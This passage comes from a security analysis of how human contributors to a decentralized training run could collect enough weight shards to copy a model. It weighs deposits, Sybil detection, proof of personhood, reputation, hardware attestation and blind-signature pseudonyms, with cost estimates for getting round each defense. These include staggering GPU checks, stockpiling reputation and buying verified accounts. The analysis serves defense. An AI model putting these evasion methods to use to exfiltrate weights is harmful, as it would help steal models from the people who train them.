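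Organisers could lock every deposit until the end of the run. A collector of seven stages would then need about $18,000, which would stop many individuals. He could also lose the deposits if a copied model appeared in public and the organisers traced the shards to his accounts. But if he used the model privately, they would probably never find out. With a 1% chance of losing it, a $1,000 deposit costs him $10 on average.

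### Who knows whom, and who is a real person

Graph-based Sybil detection uses links between accounts, such as friendships or records of past dealings. It assumes that honest people have many links to one another, while an attacker can create any number of links among his own accounts but can get only a few from honest people. An algorithm starts from accounts that the organisers trust and follows links at random. It rarely reaches the attacker's accounts, so they get low scores. The number of fake accounts that get through depends mostly on how many links the attacker has to honest people.

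This works only if honest participants form one well-connected group and links to them are hard to get. Neither is likely among strangers who lend a GPU to a training run for a few days. Signs of friendship are also cheap to buy online. In a 2022 study mentioned on the University of Cambridge page, about ten euros bought 200 fake comments on a typical social media post. A method that lets through only a few fake accounts for each link to an honest person could stop a spammer, who may need thousands of accounts, and still admit a collector of layers, who needs a few dozen.

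Proof of personhood aims to give each person exactly one identity. Ford and Strauss (2008) proposed doing this with "pseudonym parties", social events where everyone who turns up in person receives one online persona. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can attend two. This meets two of Douceur's conditions, because everyone has exactly one body and all the tests happen at once. Other schemes use identity documents, or scans of the face or iris.

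These checks make identities more expensive, but people also sell accounts that have already passed them. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language site that advertises TikTok accounts with real-name verification, which implies that they have cleared China's national identity check. The advertisement doesn't prove that the accounts work. The market for phone verifications is better evidence of how much stricter rules achieve. A Japanese verification costs about 19 times as much as a US one, and the Cambridge team attributes high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. When Russia banned registrations on behalf of third parties, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling numbers from other countries. Even at the Japanese price, 41 verifications for a 13-stage run cost only about $200.

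Manual checks are realistic while runs are small. A 15-minute video call with each of the 176 operators in Pluralis-8B would have taken 44 hours. A run with 100,000 contributors would need about 25,000 hours, and it would be much harder to notice that the same person had called twice.

### A good record says little about copying

Systems that reward work build a record of who has done it well. IOTA's miners don't know when a validator is checking them, so they can't behave well only during checks. A good score is therefore evidence that a miner computes correctly, and organisers could reasonably use it to decide who joins the next run.

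A record of passed checks is not evidence that a contributor deletes its weights. Suppose one contributor in 50 is a collector, and collectors pass 99% of checks, as other contributors do. After a contributor has passed 1,000 checks, the chance that it is a collector is still one in 50. The chance could even be higher, because a collector with money at stake may use better machines and keep them running more reliably than a hobbyist. Giving long-standing contributors access to extra stages, as a sign of trust, would then help collectors get more of the model, although the policy was meant to keep them out.

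Other records are more useful for detecting someone who is collecting layers. An account that has held six stages in a month deserves attention, as does a group of new accounts in which each one always joins soon after another leaves. But honest contributors produce similar patterns when their machines crash or their rentals end. Shared network addresses are weak evidence too. Pluralis' *Requirements* suggests six rental companies for people without a suitable machine, so many unrelated contributors may appear to come from the same few datacentres.

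### Reputation can still slow a collector down

Requiring each new identity to work before it receives a permanent stage slows an attacker down, which matters if shards expire. If the requirement is a week of work, an attacker with one machine needs about 18 weeks to collect seven stages and 41 weeks to collect 13. To finish within a 40-day run, he needs three or four machines for seven stages and seven or eight for 13.

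If shards are useful for only four days, each machine can finish at most one of these weeks in the time available. He then needs about 18 machines for seven stages, or 41 for 13 stages. The slow reputation system and expiring shards together force him to pay for nearly all of his machines at once, though neither would do so alone. Boundary transforms applied every few seconds or minutes have much the same effect by themselves, so reputation adds less to a run that uses them.

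This only works if an attacker can't store up reputation. If a good record lasts forever, an attacker with one machine can spend 18 weeks building up 18 identities one after another, perhaps in an earlier run that he doesn't care about. When a valuable model comes along, he can use all 18 in a single day, at half an hour each, and get shards that are only hours apart. IOTA's pay system counts each score for a fixed period and then drops it to zero. If reputation expired in the same way, the attacker would have to keep all 18 identities working until he used them, but honest contributors would lose their standing whenever they took a break.

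### Checking for separate machines

Hardware checks can raise the cost of the stay if they run continuously. Suppose a run requires a one-week stay but tests each machine for only one hour a day. An attacker who staggers the tests could use one GPU for 24 identities. Each identity would then cost $8.75 in GPU time instead of $210, and the total for seven stages would fall from about $3,800 to about $160. The attacker pays the full price if every identity has to show a working GPU at the same moment, or all the time.

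Some processors contain a unique key from the manufacturer, which lets organisers recognise a machine even if it returns under a new account. They could then tie both the person and the machine to one stage. This would work against someone who owns one GPU and keeps rejoining, but much less well against someone who rents, because he can swap machines without paying more than the normal hourly price. It could also cause problems for the next customer who rents a machine he has returned, since organisers would assume that the same person had come back.

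Confidential-computing hardware is more ambitious, because it tries to hide the weights from the owner of the machine. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory, decrypts it only inside a protected area, and uses a built-in key to prove to the organisers which software it is running. If this works, an attacker who holds every stage still can't extract the weights. But the attacker has physical access to the machine, which is the hardest situation to defend against. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors by measuring timing or power use, exploiting flaws in the chips' own software, or tapping the connection to memory. The organisers also have to trust the manufacturer, because its keys are used to verify every chip. Consumer graphics cards generally lack the feature, so requiring it would have excluded most of the machines in Pluralis-8B.

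### What identity checks cost honest contributors

Long and colleagues reject central authentication as a way to stop people from collecting stages, because they expect it to add constraints and overhead. Agora, from the same company, suggests that the overhead is manageable, since its nodes verify one another's credentials. The constraints are a more serious objection, because whoever runs the authorizer can exclude people, and so can a government or hacker who gains control of it. A strict document check also excludes people who lack acceptable documents or don't want to tell an AI company who they are.

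Identity records create their own risk, because a database that links real names to stages would show an attacker whom to bribe or hack for each missing layer.

Friedman and Resnick describe a way to limit each person to one identity without recording who holds which. They call the result a once-in-a-lifetime pseudonym. In a training run, it could work like this:

1. The contributor creates a new cryptographic key and disguises it by multiplying it by a random number.
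2. An independent issuer checks the contributor's identity documents, confirms that this person has not already had a certificate for the run, and signs the disguised key.
3. The contributor removes the random number, which leaves a valid signature on the real key.
4. The contributor joins the run with that key, and the organisers tie it to one stage.

The issuer knows who has a certificate but not which key it belongs to, and the organisers know which stage each key holds but not who owns each key. Friedman and Resnick point out that if somebody uses a certificate straight away, the issuer can guess whose it is from the timing. Contributors can avoid this by waiting a random time before they join. The scheme protects privacy much better than a list of names does, but everyone still has to trust the issuer to give each person only one certificate.

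### Real people who work together

Even a perfect system of this kind can't stop real people from pooling their shards or selling them.

An attacker who buys shards pays whatever a contributor will accept for a copy, instead of paying for an identity. She doesn't have to rent machines or wait, because the sellers have already done both. They also know which stages they hold, so she can buy only the ones she lacks and needs S sellers instead of S × H_S identities. At $500 a copy, seven stages would cost $3,500 and 13 would cost $6,500, about the same as or less than collecting them through one-week stays with cheap accounts.

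Buying carries a risk that fake accounts don't, because real people can report the attacker. If each person she approaches has a 10% chance of reporting her, and the rest all sell, she has a 48% chance of getting seven stages without being reported and a 25% chance of getting 13. Strict identity checks help by forcing her to involve other people, and splitting the model into more stages forces her to involve more of them. Neither measure does much against a group of friends who trust one another and joined the run under their own names.
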